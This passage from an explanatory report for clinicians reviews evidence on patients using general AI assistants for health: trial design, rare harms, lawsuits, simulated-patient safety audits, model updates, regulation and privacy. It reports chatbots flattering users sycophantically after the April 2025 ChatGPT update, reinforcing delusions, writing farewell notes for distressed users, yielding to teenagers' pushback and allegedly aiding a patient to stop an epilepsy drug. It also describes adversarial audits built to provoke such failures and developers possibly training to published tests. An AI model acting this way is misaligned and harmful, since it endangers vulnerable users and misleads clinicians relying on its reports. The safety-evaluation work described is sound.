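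The formula counts only people who finish the trial, so researchers need to recruit extra to allow for dropout. If 40% leave, as in the ChatGPT group, they need to start with about 290 people per group to finish with 175. They also have to estimate the effect size in advance. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies of AI therapy chatbots and finds an average effect of 0.40 on depression, with large differences between studies, and almost no effect on anxiety. Since a fair comparator usually shrinks the effect, 0.3 is a reasonable planning figure for a general assistant, though it may still be optimistic.

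### Testing the recommendation itself

Even a good trial of ChatGPT would not show what happens when doctors recommend it. Some patients would ignore the advice, and others already use ChatGPT. Some might use it for things the doctor never mentioned, or cancel their next appointment. To measure these effects, researchers could randomly assign clinicians either to recommend an assistant to suitable patients or to consult as usual. They would compare all the patients in the two groups, whether or not they had followed the advice.

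Such a trial has to be much larger. If 34% of patients use an assistant anyway and a recommendation raises this to 64%, the recommendation changes what only 30 in every 100 patients do. An effect of 0.3 among those 30 becomes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when averaged over everyone. The formula gives 15.68 / 0.0081, or about 1,940 patients per group, eleven times as many as before.

The trial would need even more patients than this, because patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another and so add less information than unrelated patients would. If each clinician enrolled 20 patients and 2% of the variation in scores came from differences between clinicians, each group would need about 2,700 patients and 135 clinicians.

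No published trial seems to have randomised clinicians' advice about general assistants. The Sichuan experiment comes closest. The hospital sent a link to randomly chosen patients and encouraged them to use it, but only 17% did. At that rate, the 0.3 effect shrinks to 0.05, and a trial needs about 6,000 patients per group, roughly the number Chen and colleagues had. They also estimated the effect on patients who used the chatbot by dividing the overall fall in prescriptions, 4.6 percentage points, by the share of users, 0.17, which gives a fall of 27 points.

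That division assumes that the invitation changed nothing except whether people used the chatbot. This is less likely to hold for a doctor's recommendation, which could also lead existing users to trust the answers more or use the chatbot more carefully. Comparing the two whole groups remains valid either way, and that comparison is what matters to a clinician deciding what to say.

A trial on this scale is feasible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that randomised the clinical officers who see patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. It tested AI for clinicians rather than advice to patients, but a trial of advice would be organised similarly. Researchers could save money by taking blood pressure readings, prescriptions and appointments from medical records, as Chen and colleagues did. They could also add a third group of clinicians who give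 only safety guidance to patients already using a chatbot.

### Keeping pace with new models

The usual objection to such trials is that the model will be obsolete before the results appear. Huang, Xin and colleagues began the trial reported in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* in February 2024 and published it in June 2026. There are also few trials. *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (KeAi, 2026) reports that a search for randomised trials of language models in digestive disease found only 14, ten of them still running.

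But a trial need not take two years. The Sichuan experiment enrolled its patients in a month, and Luettgau and colleagues followed people for two to three weeks. They also learned more from each participant by varying three features of the chatbot at once and comparing the combinations. Much of the delay in other trials comes from slow recruitment and publication. Better funding and early release of results could shorten it.

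A platform trial would further reduce the number of patients needed. It keeps a permanent control group while chatbots join and leave, and it compares each chatbot with the control patients enrolled over the same months. Three separate trials with 175 patients per group need 1,050 people, but a trial of three chatbots that share one control group needs 700. When a company releases a new model, researchers can add it without setting up a new trial. The main difficulty is that people in the control group will increasingly use chatbots on their own, which shrinks the difference between groups and increases the number of patients needed.

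Researchers can also test a class of models by assigning patients to use an assistant or not, then dividing the users at random among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If all three helped about equally, a clinician would have some reason, though not proof, to expect the same of a close successor. If only one helped, the clinician should recommend only that one. Kirk and colleagues did something similar with their five versions of Llama and found that moderately friendly ones appealed to people most.

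Trials can also report outcomes in stages. For the man with swollen ankles, researchers could find out within days whether he contacted his surgery in time. For low mood, they could publish symptom scores at four weeks and again at six months, so that clinicians have an early result and the later scores can correct it. Early results can mislead in either direction. In Luettgau's trial, the dip in well-being immediately after the conversation disappeared within three weeks. In Sichuan, the fall in prescriptions faded over the following months, but patients who had received the link went on having more tests.

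## Detecting rare and serious harms

Even a large trial would probably miss a harm that happens to one user in 10,000. General assistants have hundreds of millions of users, so a harm that rare could still affect tens of thousands of people.

### The rule of three

If a harm affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that none of n patients experiences it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a trial records no cases, researchers usually rule out only the values of p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest remaining value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works well enough for more than about 30 patients.

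Google's Boston study followed 98 patients through to a doctor's appointment. Even if none of them had come to harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/98, or about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients with no cases of harm. The Sichuan experiment randomised 12,498 bookings, but only about 1,000 of those patients used the chatbot, so even if none of them had been harmed, the true rate could still have been 1 in 350.

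The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. Chatbot trials often rely on an online survey after a few weeks, and someone in crisis may not return it. Supervision can also hide harms, as it may have in the Therabot trial.

Many of the harms that matter here also happen to people who never use a chatbot, so a trial of 30,000 people would record some suicidal crises whatever it tested. Researchers need a comparison group to see whether there are more than expected. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes how researchers planned for this with an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers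 expected about 16 cases regardless of the drug, so they added comparison groups, one with 10,000 patients.

### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best estimates of how many chatbot users are in serious trouble. It estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap.

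For every 100 million weekly users, 150,000 show signs of suicidal planning and 70,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. But in a trial with 175 ordinary users, researchers would expect to see only one explicitly suicidal conversation about every four weeks. A trial of normal size therefore provides almost no evidence of how a chatbot handles such cases.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because software that looks for something rare raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in danger. A program that finds 90% of them, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, will flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. Its estimate of 1,899 would be nearly double the true number. The program could also miss people who only hint at what they are planning, so the true number might be higher or lower than the estimate.

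These figures count people who brought a crisis to ChatGPT. They don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, and the conversation may have made some users safer. OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in suicide and self-harm conversations by 65%, but it didn't give the rate before or after the update.

### Lawsuits and case reports

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.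 OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect it from product liability law. The litigation could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April a judge refused to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether ChatGPT played a part in the deaths.

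Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states' examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. A state might be able to win a case about what OpenAI told the public without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

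Two private suits allege harms closer to what a clinician would worry about with an ordinary patient. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim. In the other suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

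Doctors have published a few cases. In 2025 Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt was bad for him. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide for three months, and he arrived at hospital paranoid and hallucinating from bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not tell what he had asked or what reply he had read. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply mentioned bromide.

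More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about patients' chatbot use, and their accounts were overwhelmingly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). Therapists mostly see people who are unwell, though, and someone a chatbot helped may never need an appointment.

### What a case can show about cause

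A transcript can prove that a chatbot wrote something dangerous and that the user read it before the harm occurred. The developer can then no longer claim that its product never does this.

A transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. About a third of US adults use AI for health, so even if it made no difference, about a third of those who suffer a medical disaster would have used it. The problem is worse with suicide, since distress itself may lead people to use a chatbot. Lawyers take only the cases they think are worth bringing, so 33 lawsuits can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs.

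Some cases support a causal claim better than others. Bromide is a known poison and clearly made the man in the salt case ill, so the only open question is how far ChatGPT led him to take it. Stopping an anti-seizure drug can cause seizures, so if transcripts confirm the schedule that Wan's parents describe, much of the causal chain would be established. Suicide is harder to attribute because it usually has several causes, and no laboratory test can isolate one of them.

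It is also fairer to compare a chatbot with human care than with perfection. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that around half of suicides are among people already receiving mental health care, and that most people who kill themselves had denied any intent when asked. A chatbot that misses a concealed plan may therefore do no worse than a psychiatrist would. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the overall risk of suicide, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them, which would probably mean linking companies' logs to medical records.

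### How to run a simulated-patient audit

An audit can test how a chatbot handles a crisis without waiting for one to happen. Clinicians invent a patient, such as a man with low mood who first says that he sleeps badly, mentions several messages later that he has been giving his things away, and admits to suicidal thoughts only if the chatbot asks. They also write down what a good reply should do at each point. A language model then plays the patient, because a fixed script would soon stop matching the chatbot's replies.

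The test conversation has to be long enough for the patient to reveal things gradually, and testers have to run it several times because the replies vary. If a chatbot handles a scenario well in three runs out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, since a chatbot that failed that often would still pass all three runs about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05). By the rule of three, sixty clean runs would lower that limit to about 5%.

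Graders then score the replies. Most large audits use another language model for this and check its scores against those of clinicians, but clinicians often disagree with one another. Psychiatrists and psychologists working for OpenAI agreed on 71% to 77% of replies, though some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two graders who each called half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. Correcting the midpoint, 74%, for that gives (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

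A clear scoring guide seems to help clinicians agree when they grade chatbot conversations. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and reports that 15 clinicians in the first round of grading chose the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 in a later round with 90 conversations.

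An audit should count false alarms as well as missed dangers. If every simulated patient is in crisis, a chatbot that answers every message with a helpline number gets a perfect score. The Mount Sinai team found both kinds of error in ChatGPT's health section because their scenarios included minor complaints.

### Three audits from 2026

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, simulated people vulnerable to depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated person wanted one of six things, such as agreement with a false belief or permission for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting profiles had three conversations of up to ten exchanges with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. The program playing the patient was designed to provoke failures, so the results don't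 show how often chatbots fail in ordinary conversations.

The judge, also a language model, rated how concerning the chatbots' replies were on a scale from 1 to 10. Replies to people with psychosis or mania were the most concerning, and ratings rose as conversations went on. Replacing one bad reply with a safer one improved the chatbot's replies for at least the next five exchanges, so a good answer early on may prevent several poor ones. But 404 Media reported on another test of simulated delusions, in which the safest chatbots became more cautious as conversations went on.

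Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, with an average score of 1.02, but two Claude models had played the patient and judged the replies. The researchers therefore repeated its test with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude still ranked first, though its score worsened to 1.9. The 27 clinicians who checked the ratings agreed with the automated judge slightly more than with one another, which partly reflects the clinicians' own disagreement. Matthew Nour, who supervised the project, works for Microsoft, whose Copilot was not among the nine chatbots tested.

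*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, focuses on teenagers. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the researchers copied each conversation at important moments and continued it in different ways. For example, the teenager accepts the chatbot's suggestion to tell a parent in one copy and declines in another. This produced 32,555 conversations across 18 chatbots, which were scored on 22 criteria. The researchers ran everything with and without an added instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first.

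| Kind of failure | No added instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence, or not addressing it | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instruction worked on behaviour it described plainly but had no effect on hints. Without the instruction, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal, and most chatbots gave in more often.

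The 43% failure rate needs careful reading because Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of the scenario. Failure rates were about 20% in the versions where the teenager simply accepted outside help and about 24% where the teenager simply declined it. The number of conversations also works out to roughly one run of each version per chatbot, so a result for one chatbot on one scenario could be due to chance. Their computer judge matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but mostly on whether a criterion applied. On the replies themselves, agreement was a more modest 0.66.

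The researchers read the reasoning that several chatbots record before replying. When a chatbot noted a risk in its reasoning but did not plan every necessary step, 58% of replies failed, only slightly fewer than when it missed the risk (66%). Chatbots that deliberately skipped a step usually did so because the teenager had refused help. Some of these failures may be defensible, since an experienced therapist might also hold back to keep a frightened teenager talking, although a therapist can call a colleague or see the teenager again the next week.

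The third audit comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic users. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to carry out a task, such as writing a farewell note, when the user's distress should have been obvious. Often the same reply urged the user to seek support and supplied the note, so checking only for a helpline number would miss the failure.

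Eating disorders have had less attention than suicide. The testing company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide and built another test around disordered eating, which patients may present as fitness or discipline. All the chatbots did worse on eating disorders, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Common Sense Media (2025), which tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teenagers in mind, found that companies had improved their answers about suicide but the chatbots still missed the warning signs of other conditions.

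### Companies' tests and independent ones

OpenAI's results look much better. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the company reported that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, that rate rose from 27% to 92%.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health test around cases that its existing models were handling badly. A new model will nearly always score better on cases chosen this way, even if it is no better overall. The rise from 27% to 92% is probably too large to be explained by selection alone, but OpenAI also trained the model on the same definitions of good behaviour that it used for grading. Clinicians who compared the replies found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o,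 an older model.

OpenAI's 91% and the 52% failure rate on indirect suicide risk can both be accurate. Mock and colleagues tested newer models from many companies, with teenagers who mostly hinted at their risk. They used criteria from clinicians, while OpenAI measured how well its model followed the company's own policy.

Outside testers can compare companies and have less reason to soften the results, but they usually reach the model through a developer's connection instead of the app, so they may miss protections such as OpenAI's practice of passing sensitive conversations to a safer model. The company that makes the chatbot can test the whole product and see real conversations. The Transluce project is a promising compromise, because OpenAI and Anthropic sent it anonymised patterns from users' chats to make its simulated people more realistic. However, Transluce had to trust the companies'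 choice of patterns.

### Reporting harm after it happens

If authorised therapy software harms a patient, the harm can be reported to the FDA, which keeps a public database of device reports called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and faults that could cause either, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and any doctor or patient can send in a report.

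Many incidents are never reported to MAUDE, and most of the reports it does receive are unconfirmed. It also doesn't record how many people use each device, so it can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs. It can still help identify possible problems, because ten similar reports about one product can lead the FDA to investigate, even if none of them proves anything alone.

General assistants have no equivalent, and OpenAI need not publish the complaints it receives. The non-profit AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from news reports, so it mainly contains incidents that journalists chose to cover. Most of what the public knows about serious harm comes from lawsuits, which are filed long after the event. If a man stopped his blood pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice and had a minor stroke, his case would probably not appear in any of these places.

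A doctor might not learn that a chatbot contributed to a patient's harm, since patients seldom mention using AI. When someone has unexpectedly stopped a drug, delayed coming in or developed a strange new belief, it is worth asking whether they discussed it with a chatbot. If the patient agrees to save the conversation, the doctor will have a record of what the chatbot said, which the doctors in the bromide case lacked.

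### What an adequate audit would contain

An audit that a clinician could rely on would test the product patients use, covering the free and paid versions separately, with the app's memory switched on. People from outside the company would run the audit, keep some scenarios secret and publish the scoring guide. At least two clinicians would grade a sample of the conversations without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and the report would state how often they agreed, corrected for chance.

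The simulated patients should include teenagers and people with psychosis, mania, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, some of whom only hint, refuse help or return to the subject a week later. None of the three audits tested more than a single conversation at a time, yet the man with low mood might talk to his assistant every night for months. Some patients should take drugs that are dangerous to stop, such as anti-seizure medicines. Others should write in poor English or in another language, which Mock and colleagues leave to future work. Many should have nothing seriously wrong, to show how often the chatbot alarms people needlessly.

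The most serious scenarios need dozens of runs each, which a computer can do cheaply. Some real people should also take part, under supervision and in scenarios that are safe for them, because the simulated patients in the Oxford experiment did not predict where real participants went wrong.

Testers would have to repeat all this after each major update. Newer models were generally safer in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, but Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Weilnhammer and colleagues have released their software, and Transluce plans to release its own by the end of 2026, so a hospital or professional society could rerun the tests without waiting for the chatbot's developer.

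## What developers should disclose, and what happens when the model changes

A trial or audit describes the version tested, but patients are often using a newer one by the time the results appear. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, by Artificial Analysis's count, while a trial can take two years. Developers could narrow this gap by announcing each change and publishing new test results, but device law does not require the companies behind general assistants to do so.

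### How evidence ages

Findings about a model's accuracy go out of date faster than findings about how people use it. Whether GPT-4o missed or caught a brain bleed in 2024 is weak evidence about the model a patient uses today. Behavior can persist across models. For example, users ignored correct suggestions in the Oxford experiment, and physicians did much the same with a 2026 model.

Drug companies face a similar problem when they change how they make a tablet. They can often avoid repeating the original trial by showing that the new tablet produces the same level of the drug in the blood. This works because the blood level predicts the effect.

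A test of urgency advice could serve the same purpose for a chatbot. Doctors already know that a man with heart failure benefits from prompt care, so a new model that recognises his symptoms as reliably as the old one should be about as useful to him. There is no such measure for low mood. Even if the small benefit that Kuta and colleagues found for ChatGPT was real, nobody knows which feature of the conversations produced it, so nobody can check whether the next model has kept that feature. A model change therefore weakens the evidence for treatment more than the evidence for triage.

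Developers make some of these changes without renaming the product. For example, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a paper that names only "GPT-4o" does not identify which version its participants used.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

One of those updates made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users and please them even when they were wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

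In the later stages of training, a model writes many replies and the developer scores them with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe or popular. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, partly because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

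OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the company's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. A clinician who judges a chatbot by patient satisfaction could make the same mistake.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT gave affirmations about hunger to a user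 who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

A doctor who had tested ChatGPT earlier that week would have had no warning that it had changed. If her patient had written on Saturday that he felt fine and planned to stop his amlodipine, the chatbot might have been more agreeable than the version she tested. The episode shows that safety can change overnight, but not how much harm the change did, because nobody has published a count of people harmed that weekend.

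Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for behaviour such as sycophancy, to treat it as a reason to block a release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These commitments are useful but voluntary.

### How authorised devices handle change

The maker of an authorised device generally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Applying each time would be slow for AI software, which makers improve by retraining. They can avoid repeated applications by asking the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, set out how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

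Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan for updating a device should contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test with a pass mark that the maker sets in advance. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will apply the changes automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version.

For example, an authorised app might advise people with swollen ankles how soon to seek care. Its plan for updates could allow retraining on newer messages if the app still recognises at least 95% of urgent cases and wrongly flags no more than 30% of non-urgent cases as urgent.

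| Change the maker wants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrained version recognises 96% and wrongly alarms 28% | The maker can release it, record the change and update the label |
| Retrained version recognises 97% but wrongly alarms 38% | It fails the plan, so the maker cannot release it under the plan |
| The app will accept readings from a smart scale | Allowed only if the plan lists this input and the app passes the test for it |
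| The app will also offer therapy for low mood | A new application, because the intended use has changed |

Releasing the failed version would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or go to court. The label should tell users that the app has a change plan and, as the maker carries out the plan, describe the changes, the device's current performance and how users will hear about updates, for instance through a version history.

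The plan suits software with one job better than open conversation. If a supplier withdraws a foundation model, the maker of a therapy app built on it might have to switch to another, which it could hardly have described in advance. The FDA's advisers recognised this problem in November 2025. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) lists the questions they left open, including how specific a plan for generative AI can be, what limits to put on automatic updates and how to tell users about them. Committee members also worried that a company might use an old FDA decision to defend itself against lawsuits after its product had changed.

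### What a general assistant would need

A general assistant could borrow three parts of this system without becoming a device. The app would need to show users the exact version they are using, including whether an automatic system has switched them to a different model partway through a conversation. The developer would need to announce each update and say what had changed. Before each release, it would also need to rerun a fixed set of health tests and publish the results beside thresholds it had set in advance.

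The tests need enough cases to notice a decline. Suppose the old version misses 5% of urgent cases and the new one misses 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

separate urgent cases. Fewer would do if both versions answered the same cases. The Mount Sinai team had 60 scenarios in all, and only some were emergencies, so rerunning them would reveal a large improvement but could miss a doubling of the error rate. A developer can run 431 cases in hours, and the main expense is paying doctors to write them and agree on the answers.

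Companies could object that such checks would delay improvements, but automated retests add little delay, and a developer could allow itself an emergency exception for reversing a change. Freezing each version for a year would keep patients on worse models, since newer models have mostly done better in safety audits. It could also block quick fixes like OpenAI's withdrawal of the bad ChatGPT update within days. A better objection is that developers may train specifically for the tests they publish thresholds for, so outside testers would have to keep some of the cases secret.

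### What companies publish now

Developers usually describe a major model's tests and known risks in a system card published with the model. OpenAI says it publishes system cards for big launches, so a smaller update may come with only release notes. A system card also describes the model more than the app that patients use. Published scores can be wrong at first, as the health results for GPT-6 Astra were.

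OpenAI has published more about health than the law requires, but the figures leave out much of what a clinician needs:

| Subject | What OpenAI has made public | What a clinician would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Health errors | A 71% fall in replies with a flagged factual problem | The starting rate, and separate rates by age, language and reading level |
| Physician reviewers | Doctors wrote test cases and compared 3,500 replies | Whether doctors check samples of ordinary conversations, and who chooses the samples |
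| Crisis handling | Estimates of how many users are in crisis, and scores on difficult test conversations | Whether a person ever sees a flagged conversation, and how often the system misses one |
| Advertising | A statement in January 2026 that adverts would not appear near conversations about health | How it decides what counts as health, and whether those chats affect adverts elsewhere |
| Funding of evidence | That it ran its own comparison of the model with physicians | Who paid the graders, and whether it withheld any unfavourable results |

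Separate error rates matter because an average can hide a group the chatbot serves poorly. If it misses 4% of urgent cases among the 90% of users who write fluent English and 20% among the rest, the overall rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. That figure would badly mislead a doctor whose patients mostly write in a second language.

### Privacy outside HIPAA

HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), the main US health privacy law, covers health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, most doctors and hospitals, and contractors who handle patient information for them. It does not cover OpenAI when a patient uses an ordinary ChatGPT account. HIPAA therefore protects the man's kidney results in his clinic's records, but not the copy he pastes into ChatGPT.

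HIPAA would still bind his doctor if she pasted the same results into her own consumer account. In Benton (2026), *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Jordan Dale of Houston Methodist Hospital gives this as one reason clinicians hesitate to use such tools with a patient's records in the office. A hospital can buy a version of a chatbot under a contract that brings the developer within HIPAA, but that contract does not cover the app on a patient's phone.

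Other laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and in 2023 it made the online therapy company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Some states have their own health privacy laws. These mostly hold a company to what it has told users, so the company's terms matter a great deal. In late 2025 the terms for ordinary consumer accounts differed considerably:

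| Assistant | Does the company train on chats? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user switches this off | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
| Claude | Only if the user's setting allows it | Up to five years if the setting allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after the user deletes them |
| Gemini | Yes, unless the user turns off activity history | 18 months by default, but up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

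Companies revise their data-retention terms, so a clinician should send patients to the settings page instead of quoting retention periods. Deleting a chat doesn't guarantee that the company erases it. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

Health sections may offer more protection. When OpenAI announced its own, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. But most of the early users' health conversations took place outside the section, under the ordinary terms. Dale points out that very few people read privacy policies, and suggests thinking twice before sharing a full medical record. The man can ask what a potassium result of 5.4 means without uploading the page that shows his name, address and date of birth.

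### Templates for disclosure

The American Psychiatric Association's app evaluation model has clinicians ask questions in a set order. They start with the app's background, such as who makes it and who pays for it, then move to privacy and safety, clinical evidence, ease of use and whether the patient can share the data usefully. If an app fails an early step, clinicians can skip the later ones. The association doesn't score or endorse apps, because the right choice depends on the patient.

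The evaluation model works quite well for a general assistant, and it would have a clinician check privacy before considering how good the answers are. However, its screening question about whether the maker has updated the app in the last 180 days needs adapting. An abandoned app may be unsafe, but a recent update to a chatbot is also a reason to check whether the evidence still applies.

The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, has a model card template for developers. It covers a tool's intended use, known risks, development data, funding and upkeep, and its results for usefulness, fairness and safety. The card is meant for hospitals choosing a tool with a defined purpose. A developer could fill in one card for explaining laboratory results and another for advising patients how urgently they need care, but a single card for all of ChatGPT would be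 too vague to be useful.

The US government required something similar from January 2025 until this winter. Certified electronic record software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 facts about the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the developer, funding source, release and revision dates, and intended and out-of-scope uses. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label. The requirement never applied to ChatGPT, but it showed what a regulator thought professionals needed to know about much simpler software.

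The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, is dropping the requirement. Its final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The 31 disclosures end on 28 December 2026 (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*). ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule.

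ONC is probably right about busy clinicians. But most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Many of these tools also fall outside FDA device review. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 items in their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update.

The blog's example of a Medicare pilot shows why funding also belongs on the list. In the pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The payment scheme may not have caused the AI's lower approval rate, but a hospital would want to know how vendors are paid before relying on the tool.

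### Disclosures to ask for

A doctor whose patients use free accounts has no contract with OpenAI, and a letter from her alone may get no reply. A professional society or a large health system has a better chance of getting answers and could publish them. If a developer does not answer one of these questions, the clinician can still make the decision listed beside it by assuming the less favourable answer.

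| Ask the developer for | Decision it affects |
|---|---|
| The exact version on the free and paid plans, and the date of its last change | Whether a published study applies to this patient |
| A public notice of each update, with known limitations | When to repeat a local check or revise advice to patients |
| The uses it excludes | Whether a suggestion would contradict the maker's own terms |
| Missed emergencies and needless alarms on the current version, with the number of cases and the threshold | Whether to suggest it for questions about new symptoms |
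| The same rates by age, language and reading level | Whether the suggestion suits this particular patient |
| Results of sycophancy tests in long conversations | Whether to suggest it for emotional support over several weeks |
| What happens when a user mentions suicide, and whether a person ever sees it | What crisis arrangements the patient needs outside the app |
| Rules on training, human review, storage and deletion | Whether the patient should connect records or ask only general questions |
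| How adverts and commercial partners affect health conversations | Whether to warn the patient about product suggestions |
| Who paid for each study it cites, and any results it has not published | How much weight to give the company's evidence |

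## The clinician's professional and legal responsibility

A doctor deciding whether to suggest ChatGPT usually lacks most of the disclosures she would want. If the suggestion goes wrong, a court or licensing board would judge her mainly by what other careful doctors do and by what she told the patient.

### What professional bodies advise

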